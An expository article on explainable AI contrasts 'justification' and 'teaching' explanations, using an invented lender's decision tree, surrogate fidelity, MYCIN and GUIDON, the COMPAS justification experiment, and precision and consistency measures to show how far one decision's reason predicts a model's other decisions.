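# Justification and teaching explanations: when the reason for one decision predicts a model's other decisions

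## Background: a model, its decisions and a worked example

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of computer science that tries to make the decisions of automated systems understandable to people. Much of its work concerns single decisions, as when an applicant or a regulator wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan. A true answer may give them no idea what the model will do with the next application. If it also holds for many other applications, anyone who understands it can predict those decisions too. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call the narrow kind of explanation justification and the wide kind teaching. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary from machine learning, and a model small enough to check by hand helps.

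### Classifiers and their inputs

A classifier puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse". An attribute, which many authors call a "feature", is a property of the case that the model can use, such as a person's income. An input is a list of values, one for each attribute. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) number the attributes from 1 to *m* and give each attribute *i* a domain *D*ᵢ of possible values, which may be ordered, like incomes, or categorical, like blood types. The input space is the set of all combinations of these values, and the classifier is a function *f* from that space to the classes.

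Programmers rarely write *f* themselves. A learning algorithm produces it from training data, which consists of past inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and their correct labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The algorithm searches a family of candidate models *h* for the one with the smallest average error, (1/*n*) Σ *S*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where *S* is the error measure the designers chose. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) states the problem in this form and strictly distinguishes the algorithm from the model it produces. The model classifies new cases, so someone who asks why the bank said no is normally asking about the model.

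With only two attributes, one could draw the input space as a map and colour each point by the class the model gives it. The decision boundary is the line where the colour changes. With three attributes the boundary is a surface, and with three hundred it cannot be drawn, but a person who knew exactly where it ran could still predict every decision the model would make. An explanation of one decision shows at most a small part of the boundary.

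Some combinations of input values are possible on paper but never occur, such as sixty years in the same job on an income of almost nothing. Any claim about what a model does "mostly" or "usually" therefore needs a population of inputs, meaning the cases that do occur, weighted by how often they occur. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat this population as a probability distribution over the input space. In their example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably leave out marsupials if people use the system in North America, but not if they use the same system in Australia, where the animals are different.

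### A lender's decision tree

An invented lender knows three things about each applicant: the debt ratio (a measure of how heavily the person is already in debt), annual income in thousands, and years in the present job. Its classifier is a decision tree. Classification starts at the root, with a test that compares one attribute with a threshold. The result determines which branch to follow, and each branch leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the decision.

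The lender's tree has its root test on the debt ratio.

- If the ratio is above 0.4, the tree approves incomes of 60 or more and refuses the rest.
- If the ratio is 0.4 or less, it approves anyone with two or more years in the job. Of the others, it approves incomes of 60 or more and refuses the rest.

That makes five leaves. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and let them be the population. They fall into the leaves like this:

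| Debt ratio | Years in the job | Income | Decision | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.4 | not tested | under 60 | refuse | 250 (100 of them under two years in the job) |
| above 0.4 | not tested | 60 or more | approve | 150 |
| 0.4 or less | two or more | not tested | approve | 400 (230 of them with income under 60) |
| 0.4 or less | under two | 60 or more | approve | 80 |
| 0.4 or less | under two | under 60 | refuse | 120 |

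In all, the lender approves 630 people and refuses 370. The figures in brackets describe applicants by an attribute that the tree never tested for them. That attribute had no effect on the decisions about those applicants, but it matters to anyone using the reason for one applicant's decision to predict another's.

Each test in this tree compares one attribute with one number, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces, each at one threshold. Even in a tree with five leaves and three attributes, the effect of income depends on the rest of the application. Someone with a debt ratio of 0.3 and one year in the job crosses the boundary from refusal to approval at an income of 60. If they had the same debt ratio but four years in the job, the tree would approve them at any income.

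None of this shows whether the lender makes good decisions. Some of the 370 would no doubt have repaid. An explanation can be entirely correct about a model with a bad rule, and people may want the explanation in order to expose that rule.

Decision trees have long been the standard example of a model that people can understand. Izza and colleagues describe, and then criticise, the usual way of explaining a tree's prediction, which is to give the input's path from root to leaf. One can also rewrite any tree as a set of if-then rules, one for each leaf, so the table above is the lender's whole policy in five lines. People tend to read too much into the order of the tests. Burkart and Huber note that the usual learning algorithms build a tree greedily from the top down, choosing the test that looks best at the root and never revising it. An attribute's place near the top is therefore partly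 a product of that procedure.

### Surrogates and fidelity

Most models in use are more complex than a five-leaf tree. A lender could print out all the weights of a large neural network, but, as Sheh and Monteath remark, such printouts are no use to a human reader. People call a model like this a black box. In the stricter sense, the term means a model that outsiders can study only by submitting inputs and observing the outputs.

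One way to explain a black box's decisions is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates them. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes how to choose a collection of inputs, run them through the black box, and train a small decision tree or a linear formula on the outputs. Because the labels come from the black box, a surrogate for the lender's network would learn to predict whom the network refuses, not who fails to repay.

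A surrogate is judged by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model it imitates. The idea goes back at least to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik presented Trepan in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Trepan is a program that grows a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. They limited the tree to 15 internal tests and checked it on cases held back from training. On a set of 303 heart-disease records, the network's diagnoses were 84.5% accurate and the tree's were 81.8% accurate, while the tree's fidelity to the network was 94.1%. Fidelity can also be lower than accuracy. On a set of DNA sequences, Trepan's tree was right about 87.6% of the cases but agreed with the network on only 85.7%.

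When models output a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers often measure how far the surrogate's predictions are from the original's. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 artificial inputs near the case in question and takes the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, √((1/*m*) Σ (*ŷ*ʳ − *ŷ*ˢ)²), where *m* is now the number of inputs and *ŷ*ʳ and *ŷ*ˢ are the outputs of the original and the surrogate. A lower value means higher fidelity. This measure is closely related to Craven and Shavlik's percentage, because if both models could answer only 0 or 1, the quantity under the root would be the share of inputs on which they disagree.

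Both figures are averages, so they don't show where the errors are. A surrogate with 94% fidelity might make errors scattered across the input space, or it might fail on nearly every member of one small group. Sheh and Monteath point out more generally that when an explanation comes from outside the decision process, the only way to find where it deviates from the model is to probe the input space.

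The last measurement is limited to a neighbourhood because a surrogate needn't imitate the whole model. In a toy example by Poyiadzi and colleagues, a tree with seven leaves matched a black box on 92% of a grid of points covering the range of the data. Within a smaller region, where the boundary has fewer bends, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could reach the same 92%. In a small enough region, even a straight line will do. But the surrogate then describes very little of the model, and Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that an accurate, readable model of a tiny region would be much use.

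### Local and global explanations

The field divides explanations into global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general, and local ones, which describe why it decided a particular case as it did. Surrogates can be either kind, since they can stand in for a whole model or only for its behaviour around one case. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate the local kind with a rejected loan application. They suggest that people may want global explanations for science or for detecting bias, and local ones when a specific decision needs defending. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a guide to designing explanations, still puts this division first among the properties by which to choose a method.

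The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the equations that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease as its example of a global explanation. A few equations with a few rates in them describe the whole course of an epidemic, and anyone who has them can change a rate and work out what would follow. The textbook says that such an explanation is often impossible to give for complex black-box models. Local explanations remain feasible, but it says that answering "Why did my loan get rejected?" does not lead to an understanding of the system as a whole. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) reports that newcomers find local explanations less overwhelming, which is a more practical argument for using them.

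A decision tree can supply both global and local explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that a person can understand the whole of a small tree, so it serves as a global explanation of every prediction. If the tree is large but not too deep, the path for any one input is still a manageable local explanation. A real lending system can also combine the two. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a risk model that adds up contributions from separate subscales, so that a person can read it as a whole. They also produced shorter explanations of single decisions that stay consistent with the model.

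Calling an explanation local identifies the decision it explains but leaves open which other decisions it holds for. Burkart and Huber list decision paths among the explanations that are valid only for the particular case and don't generalise to the entire model. A path doesn't generalise to the entire model, since it is only one part of the tree. But it seems odd to call it valid only for the particular case in a tree where each leaf takes in dozens or hundreds of people by the same tests. Mohseni and colleagues cite research in which users built up a picture of how an algorithm works from a collection of explanations of individual cases.

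### Two refused applicants

Two of the lender's 1,000 applicants illustrate the problem. Both have an income of 45 and one year in the job. The first has a debt ratio of 0.3 and the second a debt ratio of 0.5, and the tree refuses both. They take different branches at the root. The first goes to the test of years in the job, then to the test of income, and is among the 120 in the last row of the table. The second goes directly to the income test and is among the 250 in the top row, as one of the 100 there with less than two years in the job.

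The tree uses only these three attributes, so the second applicant is in effect the first with more debt. Predicting the second decision means answering what Mohseni and colleagues call a what-if question about the first: what would the model do if this one value were different?

Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many functions fit a single data point. "The lender refuses everyone who earns 45" fits both the first and second applicants' cases, but it is false because the tree approves people who earn 45 if they have low debts and two years in the job. If the first applicant knows nothing else about the tree, what she can predict about the second applicant and the other 998 depends on which reason the lender gives for refusing her.

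## The distinction between justification and teaching

Sheh and Monteath sort explanations by three properties: source (where the explanatory information came from), depth (whether the explanation goes back to the model's training), and scope, which is either "justification" or "teaching". They meant the scheme for people who write requirements, so that a buyer could state which kinds of explanation an application needs and an engineer could state which kinds a technique can supply.

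The scheme is older than its 2026 date suggests. The paper's newest references are from 2018, so Sheh and Monteath's complaint that the literature largely ignores teaching explanations applies to the literature of about that year. Their categories grew out of Sheh's *Different XAI for different HRI* (2017), a short paper on the explanations that people need from robots. In *Why did you do that?* (2017), Sheh also argued that decision trees are particularly well suited to producing explanations, using the example of a robot learning to drive over rough terrain.

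### Source, depth and scope

Sheh and Monteath divide explanations by source into introspective explanations and post-hoc rationalisations. An introspective explanation uses information from the process that made the decision and keeps the meaning it had there. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from another system, or from observing only the model's inputs and outputs. Some methods fall in between, such as those that look inside a neural network for intermediate patterns it has learned. Those patterns may have contributed to the decision, but the explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the operation that produced the decision.

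Under depth, an "attribute" explanation covers how the model used the facts of the case, and a "model" explanation also covers how training produced the model from its data. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. An attribute explanation might highlight the parts of the image that counted towards "weapon". A model explanation could trace the mistake to its origin in training, which might show where else the robot will make it.

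They also divide attribute explanations into those that only identify the attributes and those that show how the model used them. If the lender tells its first refused applicant (income 45, one year in the job, debt ratio 0.3) that her income counted against her, it has only identified an attribute. If it tells her that the tree compared her income with 60, she also learns how the tree used it, which she needs to know to work out anything about someone with a different income.

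Sheh and Monteath say that an explanation's scope depends on its intent. They call it justification if it is aimed at "a specific decision or group of decisions" and teaching otherwise. They think teaching explanations matter for trust because people want to know whether a system will properly handle cases unlike the examples they have seen.

They describe a wide range of teaching explanations. At one end, someone asks which other cases the system treats as similar to this one, and the system gives examples. The lender could show the first applicant a past or made-up applicant with an income of 50, six months in the job and a debt ratio of 0.2, whom the tree also refuses. She would learn one more decision but have to guess what makes the two cases alike. Further along the range, someone asks about the decision boundary, such as how much an attribute would have to change to alter the decision.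 Her decision would change if she had an income of 60 or two years in the job.

Questions about whole classes, such as what separates approved applicants from refused ones, are at the far end. This lender's tree approves people who earn 60 or more, as well as people with a debt ratio of 0.4 or less and at least two years in the job, and refuses everyone else. Anyone who understands that one sentence can predict all 1,000 decisions. Real models are rarely this simple. Sheh and Monteath warn that answers about boundaries can be very complex, and they say that even a decision tree doesn't teach if it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with many small steps.

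### What the giver intends and where the reason holds

A definition by intent suits people who write requirements, since they know what they want an explanation for. But it fits badly with one of Sheh and Monteath's examples. When a refused applicant asks how much her income would have to rise, she is asking about one decision, her own, but they list her question under teaching. The phrase "group of decisions" causes a similar problem, because the lender's 1,000 applicants are also a group.

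The larger difficulty is that an explanation intended only to justify one decision can still let the listener predict others. Suppose the lender gives the first applicant the path through the tree that led to her refusal: a debt ratio of 0.4 or less, under two years in the job and an income under 60. This is a justification, because the lender wants only to account for her refusal. But the tree refuses everyone who meets those conditions, and 120 of the 1,000 applicants do. If she knows that the reason came from the tree and that the tree applies the same tests to everyone, she can predict the other 119 refusals.

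An explanation meant to teach can also give wrong predictions. A manager training a new colleague might explain that the lender refuses people who earn less than 60. This rule covers 600 applicants, but the tree approves 230 of them.

The scope of an explanation is the set of decisions its giver means it to cover. Its region of validity is the set of inputs for which its claim about the model is true. The path has a scope of one applicant but is true of all 120 people who meet its conditions. The manager's rule has a much larger scope and fails for more than a third of it. Prediction depends on the region of validity and on whether the listener can tell where that region ends. "Your income was too low" is true of the first applicant, but it doesn't tell her which other people earning 45 the lender would refuse.

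Source is a separate matter again. The lender's tree can illustrate every combination of source and reach:

| | Lets the listener predict few decisions | Lets the listener predict many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| From the tree itself | "An income of 45, one year in the job and a debt ratio of 0.3 led to a leaf marked 'refuse'." | The five leaves of the tree, written out as rules |
| From outside the tree | "I resubmitted your form with an income of 60, and the answer was yes." | "It refuses incomes under 60, except for people with a debt ratio of 0.4 or less and at least two years in the job." |

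An outsider who had never seen the tree could work out the rule in the bottom right corner by submitting enough applications. The rule correctly predicts the tree's decisions for all 1,000 applicants, but it misdescribes the process, since it starts from income and the tree starts from the debt ratio. Most surrogates predict less well. For example, "Refuse incomes under 60 and approve the rest" agrees with the tree on 770 applicants. The statement in the top left corner describes the process accurately, but it helps predict decisions only for applicants with exactly the same figures.

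The source of an explanation affects how confident anyone can be in it, since an outsider can find a rule's exceptions only by probing. Sheh and Monteath add that the person receiving an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

### Why one decision does not fix the rule

There is a general argument that a justification cannot be enough for prediction. It runs like this:

1. Endlessly many rules fit any one decision.
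2. Those rules disagree about other cases.
3. The decision gives no grounds for choosing among them.
4. So a justification can fit its decision perfectly and leave open what the model will do elsewhere.

The first premise is Sheh and Monteath's point that many functions pass through one data point. The lender example illustrates the other premises. The first applicant's refusal fits both "It refuses incomes under 60 and approves everyone else" and "It refuses people with less than two years in the job and approves everyone else." For someone who earns 45 and has four years in the job, the income rule predicts refusal and the job rule predicts approval. The predictions are reversed for someone who earns 80 and has one year in the job.

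The refusal isn't evidence for one of these rules over the other, since both predict it. The applicant may still find one more plausible because of what she already believes about banks. Seeing more decisions would narrow the choice, but, as Sheh and Monteath note, infinitely many explanations may still fit any finite set of decisions.

An obvious reply is that the right explanation depends on how the model reached its decision. Sheh and Monteath hold that only one explanation truly matches that process. This view rules out both the income rule and the job rule, because the tree uses neither.

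The reply seems right as a claim about the model. A tree is a definite function, so someone who has the whole tree doesn't need to choose between rules. But the reply is less helpful to someone who has only a justification. The first applicant's path accurately describes the process, but only the part that handled her application. A tree that approved everyone with a debt ratio above 0.4, but was otherwise the same, would have given her the same path. Yet it would have approved the second applicant, whose debt ratio is 0.5 and whom the real tree refuses.

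The lender may also shorten the path to "your income was too low", which omits the conditions under which a low income matters. That explanation can still count as introspective, since Sheh and Monteath require only that an explanation be accurate to a particular level of abstraction. So the reply shows only that a reason predicts the decision in every case that meets its conditions, provided the reason really comes from the model and states all of those conditions. The argument still holds for the other cases.

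*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) defines a successful explanation by its effect on the person who receives it. That person forms a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. The explanation succeeds if the mental model stays coherent, meaning that the system's further behaviour does not contradict it. This definition builds on the observation that people often manage without the one true explanation by testing their ideas as they go. It does not require the explanation to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues point out that people accept explanations from one another without any guarantee of correctness, and they doubt that an explanation of an AI system can be both readable and completely faithful.

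Jacovi and colleagues also do not treat a contradiction as a failure. Suppose the first applicant concludes that the lender refuses everyone who earns under 60, and then meets an approved neighbour who earns 45. She can ask about him, learn that he was approved because he had low debts and had been in his job longer, and correct her idea. Jacovi and colleagues count this whole exchange as the explanation.

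Whether an explanation counts as coherent depends on how hard someone looks for contradictions, which is the standard's weakness. Jacovi and colleagues call the amount of searching a budget and leave its size to society or regulators. An applicant who never hears about anyone else's application has no other decisions to check, so her budget is zero and any reason that fits her own refusal will count as coherent.

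### Checkable reasons for a racist model

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how far a dishonest decision-maker could exploit that isolation. They used public records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, a privately maintained program, had scored the defendants' risk of reoffending. Of the 6,172 cases left after filtering, they set aside 1,235 as people to be judged and kept the other 4,937 as the record against which anyone could check a justification.

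They then built a deliberately racist model. It ranked people by race and used that ranking to label them high-risk or low-risk, with the same proportion of high-risk labels as COMPAS. For comparison, they used COMPAS's own labels, random labels, and an "oracle" whose labels were always right about who reoffended within two years.

Each justification consisted of up to two facts about a person's criminal record or current charge, and the claim that people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more often, or less often, than arrested people in general. The justifications could not mention race, sex or age. Zhou and Joachims found them by trying every combination of facts and keeping the ones that passed a test of statistical significance. With so many combinations, some will pass by chance. The recipient sees one comparison and can confirm it against the records, but doesn't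 know how many others the decision-maker tried.

At least one such justification was available for 88% of the racist model's decisions, between 91% and 92% for both COMPAS and the oracle, and 83% for the random labels. In 846 of the 1,235 cases, or 68%, both labels had justifications, so the decision-maker could have defended either decision. Allowing a third fact made almost no difference.

However, the recipients could verify only a claim about people with criminal records, not one about the model. Someone could check every part of her justification and learn nothing about how the model would label the next person.

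Zhou and Joachims then supposed that everyone pooled their decisions and justifications. They gave each person a single justification, chosen to produce as few conflicts as possible, and left out people whose label they could not defend. No two people with the same justification had opposite labels, because the system gave only justifications that agreed with the decision. The conflicts came from people who fitted a justification but had received a different one, or none. For the racist model, on average only 61% of the people who fitted a justification had the label it defended (the justification's precision).

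This does not reliably identify a dishonest system, because the other systems scored little better. COMPAS averaged 67%, and the oracle, which never made a mistake, averaged 66%. A reason that cites only two facts will have many exceptions even when it is given honestly, and Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold that separates bad faith from simplification. The racist model stood out when they allowed justifications to mention race. With up to three facts, its average rose from 62% to 92%, while COMPAS's rose only from 67% to 69%. An auditor could make that comparison from the decisions, without any explanation from the decision-maker.

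The experiment is limited because the racist model was a simulation and all the justifications followed one simple template, which Zhou and Joachims concede is not state of the art. But it quantifies the underdetermination argument by showing that a true and checkable reason was available for either outcome for about two-thirds of these people.

### MYCIN's rules in the classroom

An honest explanation can also account for a case without teaching. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs by applying if-then rules that its builders had worked out with physicians. When it asked for information, the user could ask why, and it would print the rule it was trying to apply. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences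 against infection. When the user asks why, it replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. Asked again, it replies that this bears on whether he has received steroids, and a third time, that steroids would be evidence for certain bacteria as the cause of his meningitis. These replies came from the rules the program was running, so they were introspective in Sheh and Monteath's terms.

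William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, through a program called GUIDON. The student played a consultant on a case from MYCIN's library, and GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey calls the original MYCIN a passive teacher. It had about 450 rules, and a student would have had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover every line of reasoning it considered. GUIDON itself chose which rules to bring up and kept an estimate of which ones the student already knew. Clancey's test of learning was whether the student would look for the relevant data and draw appropriate conclusions in new and difficult cases.

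Better delivery did not fix the problem with the rules themselves. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports that he was completely surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but neither fact appears in the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls puzzling over this rule in 1975, when he knew what all the words meant but could not see why it was correct.

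The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. The program established that a patient had meningitis before it checked whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order. The author had a reason, but the program contained no record of it. Sometimes the order had no medical reason at all. When several rules bore on the same question, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. A student who asked why alcoholism came up before steroids could get an answer that correctly described the program but taught nothing about diagnosis.

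Clancey therefore added two layers to the rules for GUIDON, a support layer below them and an abstraction layer above. Rule 578, for example, links serious burns to one species of bacterium in certain cases of meningitis. Its support layer describes how bacteria colonise a burn over the first five days and refers the student to a journal article. The abstraction layer groups rules that have the same pattern. GUIDON could use that pattern to remove the conditions that all such rules share and tell the student that the burn was the key factor.

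In his later analysis, Clancey also asked for knowledge of strategy, the plan a physician uses to decide what to consider next, and of structure, the categories the plan relies on, such as common and unusual causes of a disease. Support did not always have to be accurate. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that mechanism, but he still considers it a useful mnemonic.

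Anyone who knows MYCIN's tetracycline rule can predict that the program will not recommend the drug for a child of seven, so the rule works as a teaching explanation of the program. It doesn't teach medicine, though, because a physician also has to know when to depart from a rule. Clancey points out that experts can do this in difficult cases because they can reason about why the rule exists.

Knowing the medicine could even make someone worse at predicting MYCIN. A student who knew about the harm to teeth might expect an exception for a child with a deadly infection and no other drug to try. That exception might be good practice, but MYCIN doesn't make it. Similarly, a trainee at the lender who learns that the threshold is 60 can predict what the tree will do, but she would need to know who repays their loans to judge whether 60 is sensible. Sheh and Monteath use "teaching" to mean teaching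 about the model.

By 1993 Clancey thought he should have started by giving students the original MYCIN, showing them what it could do, and challenging them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why. That would have required them to understand both the program and the medicine.

### Other meanings of the two words

In ordinary speech, to justify a decision is to show that it was right. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for this sense. They define an explanation as a description of how a system reached its decision, and a justification as reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. In one of their examples, a lender tells a refused applicant that her debts are too high a share of her income, that the 45% limit follows from a national regulation against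 over-indebtedness, and that the same limit applies to everyone. They also observe that the European Union's data protection law does not explicitly require automated decisions to be justified in this sense, and that its AI Act mentions accountability but does not use the word "justification".

Jacovi and colleagues make the same distinction between why a system behaved as it did and why its behaviour was correct. Zhou and Joachims also call a reason a justification when its purpose is to defend a decision. Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, though he mostly uses them to mean making something clear.

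This moral or legal sense of justification is independent of Sheh and Monteath's. The 45% limit is a justification in the moral sense, and it also lets people predict refusals because it applies to everyone. The first applicant's path through the tree is a justification in Sheh and Monteath's sense, but it gives her no reason to think the refusal was fair.

"Teaching" can also mean that people teach the model. Hind, Wei and colleagues at IBM use the word this way in *TED* (2019), where they describe a method called Teaching Explanations for Decisions. They compare the method to training a loan officer, whose supervisor shows her past applications, the right decision on each, and a reason such as "insufficient salary". Each training example likewise contains a case, a decision and an expert's explanation. The simplest version joins the decision and the explanation into one label, such as "refuse,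 insufficient salary", trains an ordinary classifier on these labels, and splits each predicted label back into its parts.

The classifier therefore predicts both the decision and the reason an expert would have given for it, so the explanation need not reflect how the classifier reached the decision. That may suit an applicant, since experts can write reasons in terms she understands. It also gives auditors a complete list of the grounds for refusal, because the system chooses from a fixed set of reasons. But whether "insufficient salary" helps her predict anyone else's decision depends on how regularly the classifier gives that reason in similar cases. Hind and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets, one of tic-tac-toe moves and one of loan repayments, and scored the explanations by whether they matched those supplied with the data.

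Regional explanations come closer to teaching in Sheh and Monteath's sense. Britton (2019) proposed the category in *VINE* because local explanations don't show how far they generalise. His example is a model that predicts how many people will use a bicycle-sharing scheme. Someone who learns that a temperature of 75 degrees added 60 riders on one day still doesn't know how temperature will affect ridership on another. The global statement that warm weather increases ridership may be wrong for some kinds of day. A regional explanation might be that temperature increases ridership at weekends but matters less on weekdays.

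Britton counts an explanation as regional if an algorithm finds a region of the data where many of the points behave alike and succinctly describes that region, if the explanation describes the behaviour those points share, or both. "Regional" therefore classifies an explanation by the part of the input space it describes, while Sheh and Monteath's scope classifies it by what the explainer is trying to do. The first applicant's path can be both a justification and a regional explanation, because its conditions define a region containing 120 people, all of whom the tree refuses. However, Britton requires only that many of the points in a region behave alike, and someone who wants to predict the next decision needs to know how many.

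## Measuring how far an explanation holds

Several percentages can replace "many". A reason's coverage is the share of all cases it applies to. Its precision is the share of those cases that get the explained decision. Its consistency is how often people who received that reason got the same decision.

Dasgupta and colleagues built their framework on precision, which they call local sufficiency, and consistency. Alongside the classifier *f* they put a second function, *e*, which assigns an explanation *e*(*x*) to every input *x*. Now draw another input, *x′*, at random from the population. For the explanation of *x*:

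- coverage = Pr( *e*(*x*) applies to *x′* )
- precision = Pr( *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*) applies to *x′* )
- consistency = Pr( *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x′*) = *e*(*x*) )

Averaging precision or consistency over all the inputs in the population gives a figure for the explanation system as a whole.

### Receiving a reason and falling under it

Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference between precision and consistency with a classifier that sorts landscape photographs by biome. It labels one photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Measuring consistency means comparing this photograph with the others that received the same explanation. Measuring precision means comparing it with every photograph that contains a zebra, even those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". If the classifier labels a photograph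 of a zebra in a snowy zoo "tundra" and gives the snow as its reason, the zebra explanation becomes less precise, but its consistency does not change.

Suppose the lender tells all 370 refused applicants that their income was under 60, and gives approved applicants other reasons. Everyone given the reason "income under 60" was refused, so its consistency is 100%. But the reason applies to 600 applicants, and the tree approves 230 of them, so its precision is 370/600, or 61.7%. The justifications that Zhou and Joachims found for their racist model also had perfect consistency, but their average precision was only 61%.

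Someone who wants to predict a lender's decision about her neighbour needs precision, because she may know his income but not which reason the lender will give him. Consistency matters to someone who has the reason but not the decision, such as an auditor with letters that are missing the first line, where the decision is stated. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that average consistency equals the success rate of someone who hears the explanation and guesses each decision as often as it accompanies that explanation. Always guessing the most common decision for that explanation does at least as well, but at best it halves the errors.

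Suppose the lender gives everyone one of two reasons, "income under 60" or "income of 60 or more". All 400 people with the higher incomes are approved, while 370 of the other 600 are refused and 230 are approved. Someone who always guesses the more common decision for each reason will be right 77% of the time, compared with 71.6% for someone who guesses approval or refusal in proportion to how often each occurs with that reason.

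With only these two reasons, everyone to whom a reason applies is also given it, so precision and consistency are equal. They are also equal whenever each explanation is a path to a leaf of a surrogate tree. Dasgupta and colleagues show that, in that case, average precision and average consistency are both 1 − Σ *w*ₗ*G*ₗ, where *w*ₗ is the share of cases that reach leaf *l* and *G*ₗ is the leaf's Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group is (one minus the sum of the squared shares of each class).

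Either measure can be higher than the other. If a clerk pastes "debt ratio of 0.4 or less" into 100 approval letters and 100 refusal letters, the consistency of that reason is 50%. Its precision as a reason for approval is 80%, because the tree approves 480 of the 600 people with that debt ratio.

### A true reason that makes a poor rule

"Your income was under 60" is a true reason for refusing the first applicant, since an income of 60 would have got her the loan. As a rule for predicting other refusals, it has a precision of 61.7%, well above the baseline of 37%, the refusal rate among all applicants. It still fails for nearly four in ten applicants who earn under 60.

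The comparison matters because a precision of about 60% can also be worthless. The tree approves 63% of applicants, so "you filled in the form", which is true of every applicant, has a precision of 63% as a reason for approval.

Here are five possible reasons for the first applicant's refusal, assuming that nobody else has exactly her figures:

| Reason | Applies to | Refusals among them | Coverage | Precision |
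|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You filled in the form" | 1,000 | 370 | 100% | 37% |
| Income under 60 | 600 | 370 | 60% | 61.7% |
| Income under 60 and a debt ratio of 0.4 or less | 350 | 120 | 35% | 34.3% |
| Her full path through the tree | 120 | 120 | 12% | 100% |
| Her exact figures | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 100% |

The last row shows why precision alone doesn't make a teaching explanation. Repeating the applicant's whole input back to her is perfectly precise but covers only her. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) likewise argue that an explanation whose region is a single point has no errors but is worthless, because it adds nothing to the decision itself. An explanation that covers every possible input is no better, they find, because it would have to replace the model. They therefore treat coverage, which they call local mass, as a property of an explanation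 and not as a score to maximise.

High consistency can also be uninformative. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers an "explanation" that merely repeats the decision, such as "We refused you because we refused you." This explanation depends on the model, is specific to the case and is never false. Its consistency is 100%, but it has no precision in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense, because they require that one can tell from the input alone whether an explanation applies.

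The middle row of the table shows that a longer reason can be less precise. The first applicant has a debt ratio of 0.4 or less, and the tree tested it. But low debts help most people who earn under 60, so adding this fact to her income reduces the precision from 61.7% to 34.3%, which is below the general refusal rate. Adding a condition never increases the coverage, but its effect on the precision depends on which people it removes.

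### Paying for precision with coverage

Programs that search for precise rules usually choose conditions that remove exceptions, so the rules cover fewer cases. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrate this with Adult, a set of 48,842 American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained gradient boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees. They then used Anchors, a program that looks for a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same answer, to explain the prediction for one record. The record described a 38-year-old man in farming or fishing who had finished high school and worked 50 hours a week. The model predicted that he earned $50,000 or less.

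Anchors lets its user set a minimum precision. Dasgupta and colleagues report that with the minimum at 0.5, it returned a single condition, an education level of 9 (high-school graduate) or below. With the minimum at 0.95, it added the conditions that the person has no capital gains and that the record's "fnlwgt" is at most 116,736.

| Rule | Test records it applies to | With the same prediction | Precision | Records that received it as their explanation |
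|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 7,438 | 7,049 | 94.8% | 2,364 |
| Education, capital gains and fnlwgt | 1,690 | 1,655 | 97.9% | 53 |

The longer rule has less than half the error rate, but it applies to fewer than a quarter as many people. Someone who wanted to predict as many of the model's decisions as possible would do better with education alone, which gives 7,049 right answers and 389 wrong ones. The extra conditions also differ in how easily people can use them. People know whether they have capital gains, but hardly anyone knows their "fnlwgt", a statistical weight that the Census Bureau attached to each record. The fnlwgt condition may describe the model accurately, but a person can't use it to predict a decision without seeing the record.

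The last column shows again how far consistency and precision can differ. All 2,364 people who received the education rule had the same prediction, so its estimated consistency is 100%. The 389 exceptions were all people who met the rule's conditions but received a different rule.

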